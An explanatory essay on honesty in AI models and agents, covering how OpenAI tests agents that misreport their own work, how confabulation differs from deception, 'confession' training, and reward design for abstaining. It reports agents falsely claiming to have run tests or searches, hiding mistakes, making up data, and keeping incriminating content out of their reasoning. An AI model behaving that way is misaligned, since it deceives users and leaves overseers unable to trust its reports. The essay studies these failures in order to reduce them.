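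Another of Anthropic's tests covers 12 languages, using Google's ECLeKTic dataset. Its questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. A model may have learned a fact from a Hungarian article and still fail to produce it when the question is in Japanese. Whether a model knows a fact therefore depends on the language of the question as well as on the training data, and a model that reliably declines to answer when it doesn't know in English may guess more in another language.

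### When an agent reports on its own work

Like any other model, an agent can get facts about the world wrong, but it can also misreport what it has just done. It may claim to have run tests that it never ran, quote a figure that no tool returned, or say that a file is ready when the file doesn't exist.

Two of OpenAI's tests check for such reports. The first gives the model a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool doesn't work, and the model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. The second gives the model coding tasks and counts misleading claims in its final message about what it did, which tools it had access to, what it checked, or whether work is continuing in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed the search test ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra and misreported its coding work four times as often.

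These are large improvements, but we can't infer from them how often users encounter false reports. OpenAI selected the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, and it ran both tests without the instructions it normally uses in its products to discourage deception. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a further test called "Blocker Deception", which the October update on GPT-6 Sol and Luna also lists.

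It is unclear whether a model that learns to say "I don't know" about birthdays also learns to say "the search failed". GPT-6 Astra is more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol both in its factual answers and in its reports on its work, which is what we would expect if honesty carried over. But OpenAI changed many parts of the training at once and also penalised cheating across a range of tasks, so the two improvements could have separate causes. AA-Omniscience gives some reason to think they do, because GPT-6 Astra still answers wrongly on half of the questions it doesn't get right, even though it is far better than its predecessor at admitting that a tool is broken.

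The rewards for the two kinds of task also differ. A factual question usually has a reference answer, and a developer can score "I don't know" between right and wrong. A coding agent typically earns its reward when the program works or a judge approves the result. If only a completed task earns a point, an agent whose search tool fails has more to gain from guessing than from reporting the failure. Right-or-wrong grading creates the same incentive on factual questions, but training the model on trivia with a better reward wouldn't remove it from agent tasks.

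Agents should be easier to train in one respect, because a log records whether the agent ran a search and what came back. A program can compare the final message with the log and penalise the agent for falsely claiming to have searched, even when nobody knows the fact it was searching for, such as when the chemist was born. Checking the contents of the work is harder, but some tests now do it strictly. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of agents on legal tasks, three judges check every document against the source files. Artificial Analysis gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

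### Where guessing ends and deception begins

Suppose an agent has to find the chemist's birthday, the search tool returns an error, and the agent reports, "I searched several archives and found 12 June 1868." The date fills a gap in the model's knowledge, so it is a confabulation if it's false. But the model doesn't have to guess whether it searched the archives, because the error message is in the text it is processing.

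A false claim that contradicts available evidence still isn't necessarily deception. In a long task, the error message may be thousands of tokens back, and the model may write the kind of sentence that usually ends a successful search. A person who had lost track in this way would be careless rather than dishonest. "Deception" is a better word if the model has the right information and gives a false report because the false report will get a better reception. Several kinds of evidence would support this:

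- The model's written reasoning notes the failure before the final message conceals it.
- The model gives the correct account when someone asks about the failure separately.
- Its errors nearly always make the work look better, whereas lost or muddled information would sometimes make it look worse.

OpenAI's tests count misleading reports whatever their cause, so "deception" in the tests' names describes an effect on the user more than a demonstrated intention. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Written reasoning that shows no intent to deceive is therefore weaker evidence of an honest mistake than it was a year ago.

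In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases in which models hid mistakes or made up data, and set out how it will report such incidents in future (Constantin, *Not solved*, 2026). Hiding a mistake is closer to deception than making up data, because a model can only hide a mistake it has in some way registered. Made-up data may or may not be deceptive. An agent that fills an empty spreadsheet column with plausible numbers may be continuing a pattern, as a base model does when it completes a biography. If it then writes that the numbers come from a survey, it has also made a false claim about their source.

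Training a model to estimate its uncertainty better can reduce guessing, but it won't stop the model from hiding a failure it has already identified. Preventing that requires a reward that is at least as high for admitting the failure as for hiding it.

### Paying separately for a confession

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI proposed such a reward in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After the model gives its main answer, it is asked for a confession, an account of how fully it followed its instructions. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer.

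Suppose a coding agent claims that its program passed tests it never ran, and the grader believes it and rewards it. If the agent then confessed to the same grader, it would lose that reward. If the confession is rewarded separately, the agent keeps the first reward whatever it confesses and earns another for confessing truthfully. Training can then make confessions more honest without grading every task correctly, which is a harder problem. The method assumes that admitting a fault is easier for the model than inventing a cover story that convinces the judge.

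The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on situations unlike those in its training, including some designed to produce hallucinations. When the model misled the user in its main answer, it often admitted this in its confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest. Across tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average.

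The 4.4% failure rate is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, that rate would mean it failed to confess in more than a fifth of the cases where it misbehaved.

Confessions are also of limited use against confabulation. A model that learned a misprinted birth date in pretraining can't detect the error to report it, and one that can't distinguish a guess from a memory will confess at the wrong times. The method also doesn't discourage making things up, because a successful bluff still gets the full reward for the main answer. It does give developers a second text they can use to reject an answer or warn the user. This is most useful when the model has the relevant information but omits it from its main answer, as with the broken search tool.

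### Knowing when to stop searching

A search agent that hasn't found an answer can abstain, guess or search again. Rewards designed for single questions don't account for searching again, and adding a bonus for abstaining can make an agent stop searching too early.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and each search deducts 0.05 points. If the first search has a 20% chance of finding the chemist's birthday, it gains 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 points on average, so the agent should search. After several failures, the chance may drop to 3%. Another search would then lose 0.02 points on average, so the agent should abstain. If the developer raised the reward for abstaining to 0.8, finding the date would gain only 0.2 points over abstaining, and even the first search would lose 0.01 points on average. An agent trained with that reward would learn to say "I couldn't find it" without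 looking.

Wei and colleagues' results with the ternary reward are somewhat encouraging, because wrong answers also fell sharply when the model had search results to read. But the model received those documents along with the question, so it had to judge whether they were good enough but didn't have to decide whether to look for better ones.

A search agent also needs to distinguish between reasons for finding nothing. The archive may be offline, the agent may have searched for the wrong spelling, or no record of the birthday may exist. "I don't know" is honest in all three cases but leaves out the reason, which affects what the user should do next. If the tool failed, it is more useful for the agent to say so and add that the date of the doctorate suggests a birth year of about 1868.
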